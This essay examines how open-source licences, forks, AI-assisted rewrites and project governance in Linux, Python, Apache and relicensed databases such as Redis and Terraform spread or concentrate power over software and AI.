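# Open-source software and the distribution of power over AI and computing

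## What open source is and what control over software consists of

Open-source software is software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute its source code for any purpose. The Linux operating system is the best-known example, and much of the early Internet's basic software, such as the Apache web server, was developed on the same terms. Since about 2019, some AI developers have offered their models for download in a similar way. Advocates have long argued that such releases shift power from large companies, and sometimes from governments, to users and small developers. This argument is hard to judge because "power over software" covers several different things, including the legal right to copy a program, a say in what its developers do next, and having the staff and machines needed to run it.

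### Code, licences and weights

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language that people can read. A rule such as "if the patient is under 16, ask for a guardian's name" takes up a line or two, and anyone who knows the language can find the line and change the age. Another program, a compiler, translates the source code into object code, which the machine executes. The law professor Lessig (1999) writes in *The Limits in Open Code* that object code looks like gibberish on a screen. A company that ships only object code keeps its product closed. Customers can run the program, but they cannot easily see what it does, and changing it is even harder.

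To make a program open source, its author has to publish the source code and attach a licence, a document that grants permissions and sets conditions. Without a licence, copyright still lets the author forbid others to copy or change the published code. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let others put the code into closed products, while copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) require anyone who distributes a modified version to grant the same freedoms.

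An open-source licence gives everyone the right to change their own copy of the software, but the project's maintainers control the original and decide whether to accept changes that others send in. A developer who disagrees with them can start a fork, an independent project that begins from a copy of the code. Some projects also have a foundation, a non-profit body that holds the trademark, money or infrastructure. Most new programs use shared code that is downloaded automatically from a package registry, a service such as npm or PyPI. This code is often written by people the programs' users have never heard of.

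A language model runs on ordinary source code, but its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that the developer's computers adjust during training. Nobody can open the file of weights and find the line that sets a particular rule, such as one for patients under 16. But someone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, training it further on new examples to change its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its owner's service. "Open-source AI" is a stricter label that requires code and information about the training data as well as weights.

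### From GNU to downloadable models

In September 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, told an online group of Unix users that he would write a complete replacement for Unix, then a widely used proprietary operating system. Stallman (1983) explained in *Initial Announcement* that he could not "in good conscience" sign a software licence agreement or a promise of secrecy. He named the system GNU and offered to give it away "free", a wording he later called careless. He had meant that nobody would have to pay for permission to use the system. The GNU Project's *Overview of the GNU System* now uses the word to refer to freedom, not price.

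In the announcement, Stallman also asked manufacturers for money and for machines that could run in a residential area without sophisticated cooling. He recognized that part-time volunteers scattered across the country would normally write pieces that did not fit together. Copying Unix removed most of that difficulty because Unix already defined how the pieces should connect.

Stallman's Free Software Foundation published the GPL in 1989. GNU still lacked a kernel, the core program that divides a computer's memory and processor time among the other programs. Linus Torvalds, an undergraduate at the University of Helsinki, posted one, Linux, on the Internet in 1991. According to Lessig's *Open Code and Open Societies*, it was about 10,000 lines long and did a fraction of what people expect from an operating system. But other programmers took it up and combined it with GNU. *GNU Project*, a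 short history, dates the completed free system to 1992, when Linux came out under the GPL.

A group of developers coined the term "open source" in 1998, shortly after Netscape announced that it would publish the source code of its web browser. They wanted a name that would appeal to businesses more than "free software" did. Two of them, Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens, founded the Open Source Initiative, which still decides which licences meet its definition. Downloadable language models drew wide attention in 2019, when OpenAI released the weights of its text generator GPT-2 in stages, holding back the largest version at first for fear of misuse. Meta's LLaMA followed in 2023.

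### Three arguments about power

Raymond (1997), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, wrote that he had once believed important software had to be built by a small team working in isolation, like a cathedral. Linux accepted submissions from anyone, which he likened to a bazaar. To test whether this method would work for someone other than Torvalds, Raymond took over an e-mail program whose author had lost interest, renamed it fetchmail and ran it the same way. He explained the method's success with the line "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough testers, someone will find each fault quickly and someone will find the fix obvious. Torvalds objected that these are usually two different people, and that finding the fault is harder. Raymond went on to predict that, across the industry, closed firms "cannot win an evolutionary arms race" against communities that can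 spend far more skilled time on a problem.

The experiment is weak evidence for so large a forecast. It covered one mail utility, fetchmail, and Raymond both ran it and judged its success. Some 800 people had contributed by 2000, but the number of contributors is a poor measure of hours worked. Raymond's reasoning also depends on the premise that skilled attention is the only scarce resource "in a world of cheap PCs and fast Internet links", and he held that projects almost never die for lack of machines. He also described Torvalds as the gatekeeper of Linux, so even a bazaar project had someone controlling what went into it.

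In the 1930s, the economist Ronald Coase explained that firms form where managing people costs less than finding suppliers, bargaining and enforcing contracts on the market. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, the law professor Yochai Benkler (2002) observed that most Linux contributors follow neither a boss nor a price when they choose what to work on, which Coase's account does not explain. He called this "commons-based peer production", a third way of organising work alongside firms and markets. Its advantage is that people know their own talents and moods better than a manager does, and can try any task they come across because no one owns the materials. The work must divide into modules, many of them small enough for a person with only a little motivation to finish, and the pieces must be easy to check and fit together.

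Peer production also needs cheap equipment, the condition that matters most for AI. Benkler argues that for more than 150 years, the cost of presses, transmitters and film studios forced information production to be organised on industrial lines. In his account, inexpensive personal computers changed that and left human creativity as the main scarce input. He presented the article as descriptive and said he was not suggesting that peer production would replace firms or markets. *Peer Production and Cooperation*, a later chapter by Benkler, adds that companies hosting this kind of collaboration often keep control of the platform, which affects how the collaboration works.

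*Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* argues that software regulates people much as law does, by determining what they can do and who can watch them do it. Lessig's example is RealJukebox, a music program that secretly searched its users' hard drives and reported back to the company that made it. The program's design made this happen, without any legislature voting for it. It follows that whoever controls the code sets some of the rules, and that a government can reach millions of people by pressuring a handful of software companies. Lessig argues that open code makes such pressure less effective because users can see a hidden function and replace it. The French government reportedly asked Netscape to alter SSL, the encryption that protected web transactions, so that it could read them. Netscape answered that it could do little, because its browser code was already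 public and anyone who disliked a French version could substitute another.

Lessig heard the story from a speaker at a conference and claimed only that it showed a possibility. He conceded that governments could still regulate an Internet built on open code, for instance if most people came to carry digital identity certificates. Users can replace the module, but few people who browse the web could do so without help. Lessig addressed part of this objection. Anyone may improve Linux without permission, a condition he called universal standing, but he said it produced inequality. Decisions fall to a "council of elders" who have earned authority by writing code that works. Chun raises a different objection in *Controlling Code*, that being able to see the code is not the same as owning it or the system it runs on.

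Raymond, Benkler and Lessig make separate claims. Raymond's is about which method produces better software, Benkler's is about how people can organise work without managers, and Lessig's is mainly about what a state can impose. None of the three is based on measuring who ended up with the users or the revenue.

### Open code in concentrated markets

Slater and Masiello (2023) argue in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?* that open alternatives can restrain powerful companies and still leave them powerful. Firefox, an open-source browser, pushed its rivals to improve, yet a few companies' browsers still account for most use. Android is harder to reconcile with the hope that open source will spread power, because the open product is itself the dominant one. Its code is open, but Google keeps significant control over its development, and governments have brought antitrust cases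 over Google's conduct in the markets around it. Slater and Masiello expect money and control to concentrate in whatever complements the free component, such as services built on top of it.

Slater spent fifteen years on Google's public policy team and both authors run a policy consultancy, so they have a professional interest in the debate. The essay also relies on examples and doesn't measure anything. But the examples are enough to refute the strong claim that open code by itself makes a market less concentrated.

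Slater and Masiello also point out that a programmer with the source code can rewrite any part of a program, while a developer who fine-tunes LLaMA inherits the choices Meta made in the original training and cannot undo them without training a model from scratch. That was expensive even in 2023. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train. BLOOM, a model built by a collaboration of over 1,000 researchers, shows that outsiders could do it for less, but they needed 117 days on a French public supercomputer and a computing grant worth about €3 million. Benkler's condition that equipment be cheap and widely held is therefore met reasonably well for fine-tuning but poorly for training from scratch. Slater and Masiello leave the outcome open, because they think it depends on whether smaller organisations can build models good enough for most uses, even if large firms always have the best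 ones.

### Access, exit, voice and capacity

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for four things. Access is the freedom to use a system, exit is the freedom to leave with a copy, voice is the ability to influence how the system develops, and capacity is having the resources to do any of these. The terms exit and voice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how customers and members respond when a firm or organisation gets worse, either by leaving or by staying and complaining. He saw that the two interact, because managers pay more attention to people who could credibly leave.

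Suppose a hospital chooses PostgreSQL, an open-source database, for its patient records. It pays no licence fee and can read and alter the code freely. To save on staff, it rents the database from a cloud company, which runs PostgreSQL and adds closed tools for backup and search. A few years later, the records system relies on those tools. The hospital can still download PostgreSQL, but the records system will not run on that copy without the tools, so the hospital would have to rebuild the system to leave the cloud company.

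The hospital also wants a function that deletes records after a legal time limit. It can ask for one on the project's mailing list, but if Lessig is right that proposals in such projects are made in code, a request alone will not carry much weight. Nobody at the hospital could write the function, and to hire someone who could, it would have to match what banks and cloud companies pay. Most of its trouble with exit and voice comes from this lack of capacity, which the licence does not address.

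Conversely, a paying customer of a closed product can have more voice in its development than a user of an open one. A large hospital chain that buys a closed database on a multi-year contract may never see the source code, yet get the deletion function it wants within months, because the seller is afraid of losing the account.

### Measuring concentration

For markets there is a standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which carries the same Hirschman's name. It is the sum of the squared market shares:

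HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one firm's share as a fraction of the whole. With three firms holding 50, 30 and 20%, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A monopoly scores 1, and a market of many tiny firms comes close to 0. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, which is why three equal firms would score lower, at 0.33. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. Some authorities work in percentages, which turns 0.38 into 3,800 on a scale up to 10,000.

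The result depends heavily on what the analyst counts. If 100 companies each have 1% of customers and all sell fine-tuned versions of one developer's open-weight model, the HHI is 0.01 when calculated by seller and 1 when calculated by who trained the underlying weights. The lower figure shows how customers are divided among sellers, while the higher one reflects that a single developer made the training choices that, on Slater and Masiello's account, all 100 companies inherit.

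## Licences and the right to fork

Of the four kinds of power, a licence can directly grant only access and exit. Open-source licences grant them through copyright, the same law that companies use to keep their software closed.

### From copyright to copyleft

A programmer owns the copyright in code as soon as it exists. That right covers the text of the program, not its function, so a competitor may write different code that does the same job.

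The MIT licence is a few sentences long and removes most of the owner's control over the software. Anyone may use, copy, change and sell it, even as part of a closed product, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence text.

The GPL comes with a much heavier condition. Suppose a programmer publishes a photo editor under the GPL, and a company adds a new filter and sells the result. Copyright forbids copying or changing the editor without permission, and the GPL is the only permission the company has. It requires the company to license the whole modified editor, including the filter, under the GPL and to offer customers the source code. If the company refuses, it has no licence and the programmer can sue for infringement. Any customer who passes the editor on takes on the same duty. A weaker variant, the LGPL (Lesser GPL), lets a closed program use a shared library without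 becoming copyleft, but anyone who distributes a changed version of the library must keep it under the LGPL.

This duty to share begins only when somebody distributes a copy. A cloud company that runs a modified GPL program on its own servers can keep its changes secret, because customers send requests and get back results without receiving a copy of the program. The Affero GPL (AGPL) partly closes this gap by requiring anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the modified source code. This requirement does not apply to a company that runs the program unmodified, and the AGPL does not normally cover separate tools for backup or monitoring, which may be where the company makes its money.

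In 2018 the database company MongoDB went further with the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which requires anyone who offers the licensed software as a service to publish the source code of all the supporting software that runs the service (FOSS Force, 2024). The Open Source Initiative has not approved the SSPL, so software available only under that licence does not count as open source.

### Relicensing other people's work

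Contributors normally keep the copyright in the code they send to a project. If 500 people have written parts of a copyleft program, changing its licence requires either getting consent from all 500 or replacing the code of those who refuse. The blog post *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) calls this nearly impossible for old projects. No company can put Linux under closed terms, because thousands of people and firms own parts of it.

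Companies that run their own projects often ask contributors to sign a contributor licence agreement (CLA). Some agreements transfer the copyright to the company. Others let the contributor keep it but allow the company to reissue the code on any terms it likes. Either way, the company can sell a closed version of a GPL program, while outside contributors still have to follow the GPL. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) contrasts these agreements with the Developer Certificate of Origin, which Linux uses and which only requires contributors to confirm that they have the right to submit their code.

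If the project has a permissive licence, the company may not need an agreement, because anyone can already put the code into a product with stricter terms.

When a company changes a project's licence, the new terms apply only to new releases. The company cannot in practice withdraw the permission it gave for earlier ones, so anyone who dislikes the change can fork the last open release. Restricting a project without changing its licence can also lead to a fork. Perforce moved the development of Puppet, a tool for managing servers, out of public view, and according to Foster this led to a fork called OpenVox.

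### When a threat to fork is credible

The programmer David Wheeler compared forking to a vote of no confidence or a strike. The threat of a fork, like the threat of a strike, can influence a company if the company believes its users would carry it out. Whether it believes this depends largely on how much money and effort a fork would take.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 200 firms use a free database and that its owner's new terms would cost each of them $50,000 a year. Maintaining a fork would cost $4 million a year. If N is the number of firms, c the yearly cost of the new terms to each and F the yearly cost of the fork, forking saves money when

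N × c > F

Here N × c is $10 million, so forking costs the firms less in total than accepting the new terms. If all 200 firms split the cost, each pays $20,000 instead of $50,000. With only 20 firms, N × c is $1 million, and accepting the new terms is cheaper. The break-even point is 80 firms.

The same sums limit what the owner can charge. If the 200 firms can organise themselves, a fork becomes worthwhile once the owner's terms cost each firm more than $20,000. For a group of 20, the threshold is $200,000 per firm.

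Organising is difficult, though, because the fork is open source too. Firms can use it without paying, so each of the 200 would prefer to let the others pay. A single large user can avoid this problem. If a cloud company stood to lose $6 million a year in profit under the new terms, it could fund the whole fork itself and still be better off.

The figure of $4 million is realistic for a large project. Five companies behind OpenTofu, one of the forks discussed below, pledged nineteen full-time developers for at least five years, according to heise's *Terraform competitor OpenTofu joins the CNCF in sandbox status*. At an assumed $200,000 per developer, that comes to $3.8 million a year. It is less clear whether the companies kept their pledge. Six months after the fork, the newsletter LeanerCloud News looked at the project's page on GitHub, which hosts its code, and found only about five active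 contributors, compared with the eighteen full-time developers pledged at that time.

Most relicensing has not led to a lasting fork. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that companies had moved from open-source to more restrictive licences since 2018, and found five forks that lasted. All five followed decisions by Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis. MongoDB's change led to none. It is hard to tell from these figures how often the threat of a fork alone deters a company from relicensing, since nobody counts the licence changes that companies considered and dropped. The threat did not stop Redis, whose chief executive, Rowan Trollope, told TechCrunch just after the change, "I wouldn't be surprised if Amazon sponsors a fork."

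### Three forks compared

Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis gave similar reasons for relicensing. Each said that other firms, often cloud providers, were making money from software it paid to develop. The dates and licences in this table come from Foster's 2024 paper and 2026 slides.

| | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Search engine | Tool for setting up cloud servers | Fast in-memory database |
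| Original licence | Apache 2.0 | MPL 2.0 | BSD |
| New terms | SSPL or Elastic License, 3 February 2021 | BSL, 10 August 2023 | SSPL or RSAL, 20 March 2024 |
| Launch of fork | 12 April 2021 | 5 September 2023 | 28 March 2024 |
| Sponsor of fork | Amazon | Linux Foundation, with Spacelift, Env0 and others | Linux Foundation, with Amazon and others |
| Licence of fork | Apache 2.0 | MPL 2.0 | BSD |
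| Later changes | Elastic adds AGPL, August 2024; OpenSearch moves to the Linux Foundation, September 2024 | OpenTofu joins the CNCF, a branch of the Linux Foundation | Redis adds AGPL, May 2025 |

The Mozilla Public License (MPL) is a mild copyleft licence that applies file by file, and the BSD licence is permissive, much like the MIT licence. The Business Source License (BSL) and the Redis Source Available License (RSAL) let people read the code but restrict its commercial use. The RSAL, for example, forbids offering the software as a service.

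For the 2024 paper, Foster examined each project's commits, or accepted changes, and identified which companies employed the most active contributors. In the year before Elasticsearch's new licence, Elastic's employees added 96% of the project's new lines of code, and only three outsiders made ten or more commits. The figures were similar the following year.

Amazon had been selling Elasticsearch as a service, which the new licences prevented, so it started the fork OpenSearch. Amazon's regular contributors added 80% of new lines in the fork's first year and 63% in the year before the company handed the project to the Linux Foundation, when only six people from outside Amazon made ten or more commits. The foundation's *OpenSearch Software Foundation Marks 1-Year Anniversary with Community Growth* reports more than 400 active contributing organisations since then, and a 15-member technical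 committee that includes people from IBM, SAP and Uber. That suggests a wider base of contributors, but the number of organisations does not show how much of the work Amazon still does.

HashiCorp's regular contributors added 93% of Terraform's new lines of code in the year before the licence change. The only two regular contributors from outside the company added 84 lines between them. More than 100 companies supported a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse its decision, but in the first year of OpenTofu, the fork, only 11 organisations had anyone who made five or more commits. Those organisations supplied 31 people, none of whom had contributed to Terraform, so they had to learn the code from scratch. Spacelift, which sells a service for running Terraform, provided 55% of the new lines, and Env0 and Scalr, which sell similar services, provided another 24%. OpenTofu has lasted despite this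 narrow base, and in March 2026 CNCF (2026) was promoting the project's fifth conference.

Outsiders contributed much more to Redis. In the year before relicensing, twelve people from other companies made 54% of all commits, nearly twice as many as the company's own regular contributors. Redis employees still added more lines, because of a few very large changes. Two of the five maintainers worked elsewhere, including Madelyn Olson at Amazon, according to Techzine. In the six months after the change, nobody outside the company made five or more commits. Most of the former outside contributors had moved to Valkey.

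In Valkey's first year, 52 people from 13 companies made five or more commits, and 22 of them had previously contributed to Redis. Many forks fade early, but RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey had slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of 2025. Amazon and Google are clients of RedMonk, an analyst firm, but commit counts leave it little room for favouritism.

Foster's data also allow a rough comparison of concentration using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. For commits by the organisations Foster lists, OpenTofu scores 0.41 in its first year, as if about 2.4 equal-sized firms were doing the work. Valkey scores 0.21 in its first six months, or about 4.8 such firms. Redis scores 1 for the six months after relicensing, because all its regular contributors then worked for the company.

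### Users and cloud companies

Firms that sold services based on the software did most of the work on OpenSearch and OpenTofu. Valkey's backers were more varied and included Ericsson, which makes telecoms equipment, but Amazon still had the most contributors. RedMonk counted 30 from Amazon in April 2026 and at least three each from Aiven, Alibaba, ByteDance and Google. *Valkey turns two*, a post by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes Valkey as the default at nearly every major cloud provider. If that is right, Redis's attempt to make cloud companies pay led them to adopt a free replacement that they largely write themselves.

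Ordinary users also gained, because they could keep using the software on open terms without writing any code, and the companies behind Elasticsearch and Redis eventually offered an open-source licence again. Foster uses bookmarks and copies on GitHub as a rough proxy for use, and concludes that some users switched, especially to the two forks that began in a foundation. The forks probably added to the pressure on Elastic and Redis to return to open-source licensing, but the companies may have had other reasons. A 2024 RedMonk analysis that Foster cites found no evidence that relicensing had improved companies' financial results.

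The forks gave users an alternative and gave the larger cloud companies more influence over development. A hospital that runs Valkey can keep its software, but it has no more influence over new features than it had with Redis, unless it can pay a developer to work on them. It is probably safer from another change of terms. The BSD licence allows any company to sell a closed version of Valkey, but that company could not take over the project's name, which the Linux Foundation controls. Redis can also copy Valkey's improvements into its own product, while Valkey cannot copy Redis's new AGPL code without accepting the AGPL's conditions.

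### Rewriting copyleft code with AI

Copyright does not stop anyone from writing a new program with the same function, so copyleft has always depended partly on the cost of doing so. A company that disliked the GPL could pay programmers to write a replacement, but for a large program this was usually too expensive. In March 2026, a dispute over chardet, a small Python library, showed how far AI had reduced that cost.

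Chardet is a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, the scheme that turns its letters into bytes. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL, which it inherited from the Mozilla code he had adapted. Dan Blanchard, the maintainer since 2012, had long wanted to get it into Python's standard library, but the licence was an obstacle. Using Anthropic's Claude, he completely rewrote it in five days, a job he says would have taken months at best without help. Version 7.0.0 kept the library's name and the commands that other programs use to call it, but replaced the LGPL with the MIT licence.

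*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the maintainers had the right to relicense chardet. Pilgrim argued that they did not, and that a "complete rewrite" made no difference because its makers knew the original code well. The traditional way to avoid this problem is a clean room, in which one team reads the old program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. Blanchard answered that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code, and that he had produced it another way, by starting with an empty folder and telling Claude not to use LGPL or GPL code.

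Blanchard then published comparisons of the two versions. A plagiarism detector called JPlag found an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6 and 7, whereas most earlier releases had been over 80% similar to the one before. He also checked his session transcripts and found that Claude had read several old files. In the most serious case, Claude read all 567 lines of a file, but only after the new detection code was finished. Chardet had also been in Claude's training data, and the model could describe the old design in detail, with some mistakes, without looking anything up.

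The comparisons are good evidence that Claude did not copy the old text, but they do not settle whether the new version is legally derived from it. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also score low on similarity, yet most people would still regard it as derived. But Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for requiring version 7 to use the LGPL, because nobody had identified any protected material that survived in it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim went to court, which would be expensive and uncertain. He adds that such rewrites, if courts accept them, could threaten other software licences as well as copyleft.

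Copyleft faces a separate problem if nobody owns what an AI writes. The US Copyright Office's guidance, quoted in LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), allows people who use AI to claim copyright in "their own contributions" to a work. These can include a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material, but not the generated material itself. A copyright owner can enforce the GPL by suing for infringement, but nobody can do so for code that has no owner. This matters little for chardet 7, whose MIT licence requires almost nothing, but more for a GPL project that accepts large amounts of AI-written code.

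Linux is now such a project. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the kernel's maintainers decided in October 2026 to drop a rule that developers must mark AI-assisted changes with a tag. LPAR argues that without the tags nobody will be able to tell which parts of Linux have an owner, so the GPL will become unenforceable and American companies will be able to close the kernel off. This seems exaggerated. Linux contains decades of code that people wrote themselves, and a company that distributes the kernel has to copy that code too. The maintainers also still want developers to explain how they made a change, but in the message that accompanies it rather than in the permanent record. The argument is stronger for new, self-contained parts that AI wrote almost entirely, which a company might be able to extract and use without following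 the GPL.

Some kernel developers had a different worry that month, according to a report by the news site LWN that LPAR quotes. They feared that companies would use language models to maintain private versions of the kernel, and there seemed to be little anyone could do about it. The GPL has always allowed this as long as the company does not distribute its version. The work of fitting private changes into each new release of Linux discouraged it, and gave companies a practical reason to contribute their changes to the public version, where others could help maintain them. If AI makes that work easy, companies have less reason to share their changes, even though they are following the licence.

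Cheap rewriting also makes it easier for users to leave. Willison writes that coding agents can now produce a version of a clean-room rewrite in hours. In the earlier illustration, suppose AI cut the cost of maintaining the fork from $4 million to $800,000 a year. The 20 firms that had to accept the new terms would now save a total of $200,000 a year by forking, and the break-even point would fall from 80 firms to 16, which would be much easier to organise. Users might also replace closed programs, which they have no right to fork, by having an AI imitate the programs' documented behaviour, though contracts may forbid this. AI therefore weakens anyone who relies on a licence to impose conditions, including companies using the SSPL and volunteers using the LGPL.

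Few users could repeat what Blanchard did in five days. He had worked on chardet for more than twelve years and had a large set of test files, and some compatibility bugs still took weeks to fix. The AI can also be expensive. According to the LWN report, Linus Torvalds ends each AI coding session with a clean-up that runs for a couple of hours, which is more than a free account allows. Blanchard also controlled the chardet name. Corbet notes that the same code would have caused much less of a stir as a new library with a name like "detectchar". A new library would also have started without chardet's 130 million downloads a month.

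## Who decides what goes into a project and who hosts it

Blanchard's rewrite of chardet reached its users because he could decide what went into the project and publish the result under its name on PyPI, the registry for Python code. No licence gives users these powers. Most users never fork a project, so what runs on their computers depends largely on who holds these powers.

### How a change gets into Linux

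Suppose an engineer at a small company writes a driver for its new network card. A driver is the code that lets an operating system use a particular device. To get the driver into Linux, the engineer posts it to a public mailing list as a patch, a file listing the lines to add or remove. Other developers reply with criticism. They cannot formally block the patch, but the engineer has to fix the problems they raise or explain why no fix is needed.

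A maintainer is the first person who can refuse the patch. Linux consists of subsystems such as networking and memory management, and most of them have a maintainer who keeps a separate copy of the kernel and adds approved patches to it. The network driver may need approval from two maintainers, one for network drivers and one for networking as a whole. Either can reject it, ask for a new version or not answer. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, most maintainers also have day jobs, so an engineer whose patch has drawn no complaints may still need to keep updating and resending it. Large or controversial changes can take years.

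Approved patches go into a combined test version called linux-next, where conflicts between them show up. Every two or three months, a "merge window" opens for about two weeks, and the top-level maintainers ask Linus Torvalds to pull in the patches they have collected. Only Torvalds can add to the official repository, but he seldom picks patches individually. Of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, released in 2011, he chose 112 himself. For the rest he relied on the maintainers, who rely on others below them. After the window closes, he accepts little except fixes for six to ten weeks, and a patch that breaks a previously working system is likely to be removed.

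Torvalds can also remove code he has already accepted. Bcachefs, a file system by Kent Overstreet, entered Linux in January 2024. Overstreet kept sending new features after the merge window had closed, arguing that users needed them to recover their data. In 2025 Torvalds stopped taking Overstreet's changes and then removed bcachefs from the kernel. Overstreet still distributes it as a separate add-on, as the GPL allows, but people who want it have to find and install it themselves.

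### Who appoints the people in charge

Large projects have settled on several ways of choosing their leaders.

| Model | Who appoints the leaders | Who can remove them | Who owns the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder (Linux) | Torvalds leads as founder, and maintainers choose other maintainers informally | Nobody has a formal power to remove Torvalds | Torvalds |
| Elected council (Python) | Core developers elect five people | Core developers, by a two-thirds vote | Python Software Foundation |
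| Project committee (Apache) | The foundation's board creates the committee, which then invites new members | The board | Apache Software Foundation |
| Company-funded foundation (Linux Foundation projects) | Large paying members appoint directors, while developers usually choose the technical leaders | Each company can replace its director; technical rules vary by project | Usually the Linux Foundation |

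Linux maintainers who lost faith in Torvalds could send their work to someone else's repository, but they would all have to move at about the same time. The Linux Foundation pays his salary, which gives it some influence. Slashdot's *Kernel Community Drafts a Plan For Replacing Linus Torvalds* quotes an interview in which he said his contract had run out in the third quarter of 2025. The foundation renewed it, but the lapse was one reason maintainers discussed his succession at their Tokyo summit that year.

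Dan Williams, a maintainer who works at Intel, drafted the resulting plan, and Torvalds signed it off. It's FOSS's *What Happens to Linux After Linus Torvalds?* describes it as the first formal succession process in the project's more than 30 years. The plan, set out in the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel project continuity*, gives the organiser of the last Maintainers Summit 72 hours to open a discussion with that summit's invitees and the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board. They must announce the next steps within two weeks. The plan names no successor and does not give ordinary contributors a vote.

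Python's founder, Guido van Rossum, ran the project until he resigned in July 2018 after a bitter argument over a small addition to the language's syntax. He named no successor, so the core developers, who have the right to merge changes, compared several proposals and voted that December for a five-member steering council. They elect the council after each major release, roughly once a year, and no more than two members may work for the same employer. Van Rossum won a seat on the first council and left after one term. The council has broad powers over the language, but under its rules it should use them as little as possible. Python has millions of users, but only the core developers, about a hundred people, can vote for the council.

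At the Apache Software Foundation, companies cannot buy a seat on a project's committee. Committee members take part as individuals and keep their seats when they change jobs. Any of them can veto a change to the code but must give a technical reason. A new release needs at least three votes in favour and more for than against, and nobody can veto it. These rules make it hard for a company to take over a project quickly, though one that employs most of the active developers can still end up with most of the committee seats.

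The Linux Foundation gives paying companies a more direct role. Its largest members pay $500,000 a year and each appoint a director. Individual supporters could also elect directors until the foundation ended that right in 2016. The directors control budgets, staff and trademarks, while the projects' own technical committees decide on code. A membership fee therefore buys a say in which projects receive money for security audits, events and full-time staff, but it does not get a patch merged. Over several years, that funding could matter as much to a project as any single patch.

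### Freeman's argument

Many projects start with none of these arrangements. The few people involved know each other, and rules seem unnecessary. Jo Freeman, who was active in the American women's liberation movement, described the risks of this in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972). Some women's groups had refused to have officers or formal procedures because they wanted everyone to be equal. Freeman argued that any group that lasts develops a structure anyway. Friends talk between meetings and arrive mostly in agreement, and newcomers cannot tell how a decision was made or whom to complain to. These friends become the group's leaders without being appointed, so the group has no way to remove them.

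She accepted that a group could do without formal structure if it was small and like-minded, had a narrow task, communicated intensively and did not depend on specialised skills. Many software projects meet all these conditions except the last at first, but stop meeting the others as they attract users.

Linux fits only half of her argument. Its leaders are easy to identify, because a public file lists who is responsible for each part of the kernel and each patch carries the names of the people who passed it on. But existing maintainers decide informally whom to trust, and a contributor who thinks a maintainer is unfair can do little except try to persuade someone higher up. Python's leaders are easier to remove because they are elected, but only core developers can vote.

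There is some statistical evidence that leaders of open projects become entrenched. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill studied 683 wikis, which are websites that their readers can edit. They found that as wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and existing administrators undid more of experienced contributors' work. These wikis had formal administrators, so the result suggests that making leadership visible is not enough to keep it open to newcomers, although wikis are not software projects.

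### Who writes Linux and who approves it

The names on each Linux patch let us compare the companies whose staff write changes with those whose staff accept them. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted 2,141 developers and 227 known employers behind the version released that February. People known to have no employer for their kernel work wrote only 3.9% of the changes, and Corbet could not identify an employer for another 9.8%.

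When maintainers apply someone else's patch, they add a line called a sign-off. Laurent Pinchart points out in *What about trust?* (2025) that, strictly speaking, this only confirms the Developer Certificate of Origin. But maintainers don't normally pass on patches they think are bad, so counting sign-offs by people other than the patch's author gives a rough measure of who approves changes.

| Employer | Changes written | Sign-offs on other people's changes |
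|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Red Hat | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Renesas | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| AMD | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| Five largest in each column | 34% | 47% |

Approval of kernel changes is more concentrated than authorship, and the gap is wider among individuals than among companies. The 20 most prolific authors wrote 18% of the changes, while the 20 busiest maintainers supplied 47% of the sign-offs. Companies' shares are still well spread by the standard of other projects. If people without a known employer are counted as individuals, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is about 0.03 for authorship and 0.06 for sign-offs, equivalent to about 30 and 17 equal-sized firms. By comparison, Valkey's index for commits was 0.21 in its first six months.

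Meta leads the sign-offs largely because of Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer who works there and made 991 of its 1,544. If he changed employers but kept his role, Meta's share would fall from 11.8% to about 4%. An LWN reader raised a similar objection when Google led the sign-offs for a 2007 release, calling the result misleading because all but two of Google's came from Andrew Morton (jkm, 2007, in *Who wrote – and approved – 2.6.22*). Authorship shares can also depend on one person. Kuninori Morimoto's reorganisation of the sound code accounts for most of Renesas's 5.2%, and the company's share was 1.8% in the next release.

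Companies often hire people who are already well known in the kernel community, so a maintainer may have had authority before taking the job. That authority also depends on other developers' trust. If a maintainer accepted an employer's bad patches, other developers could see it on a public mailing list, and Torvalds could refuse to pull from the maintainer's repository.

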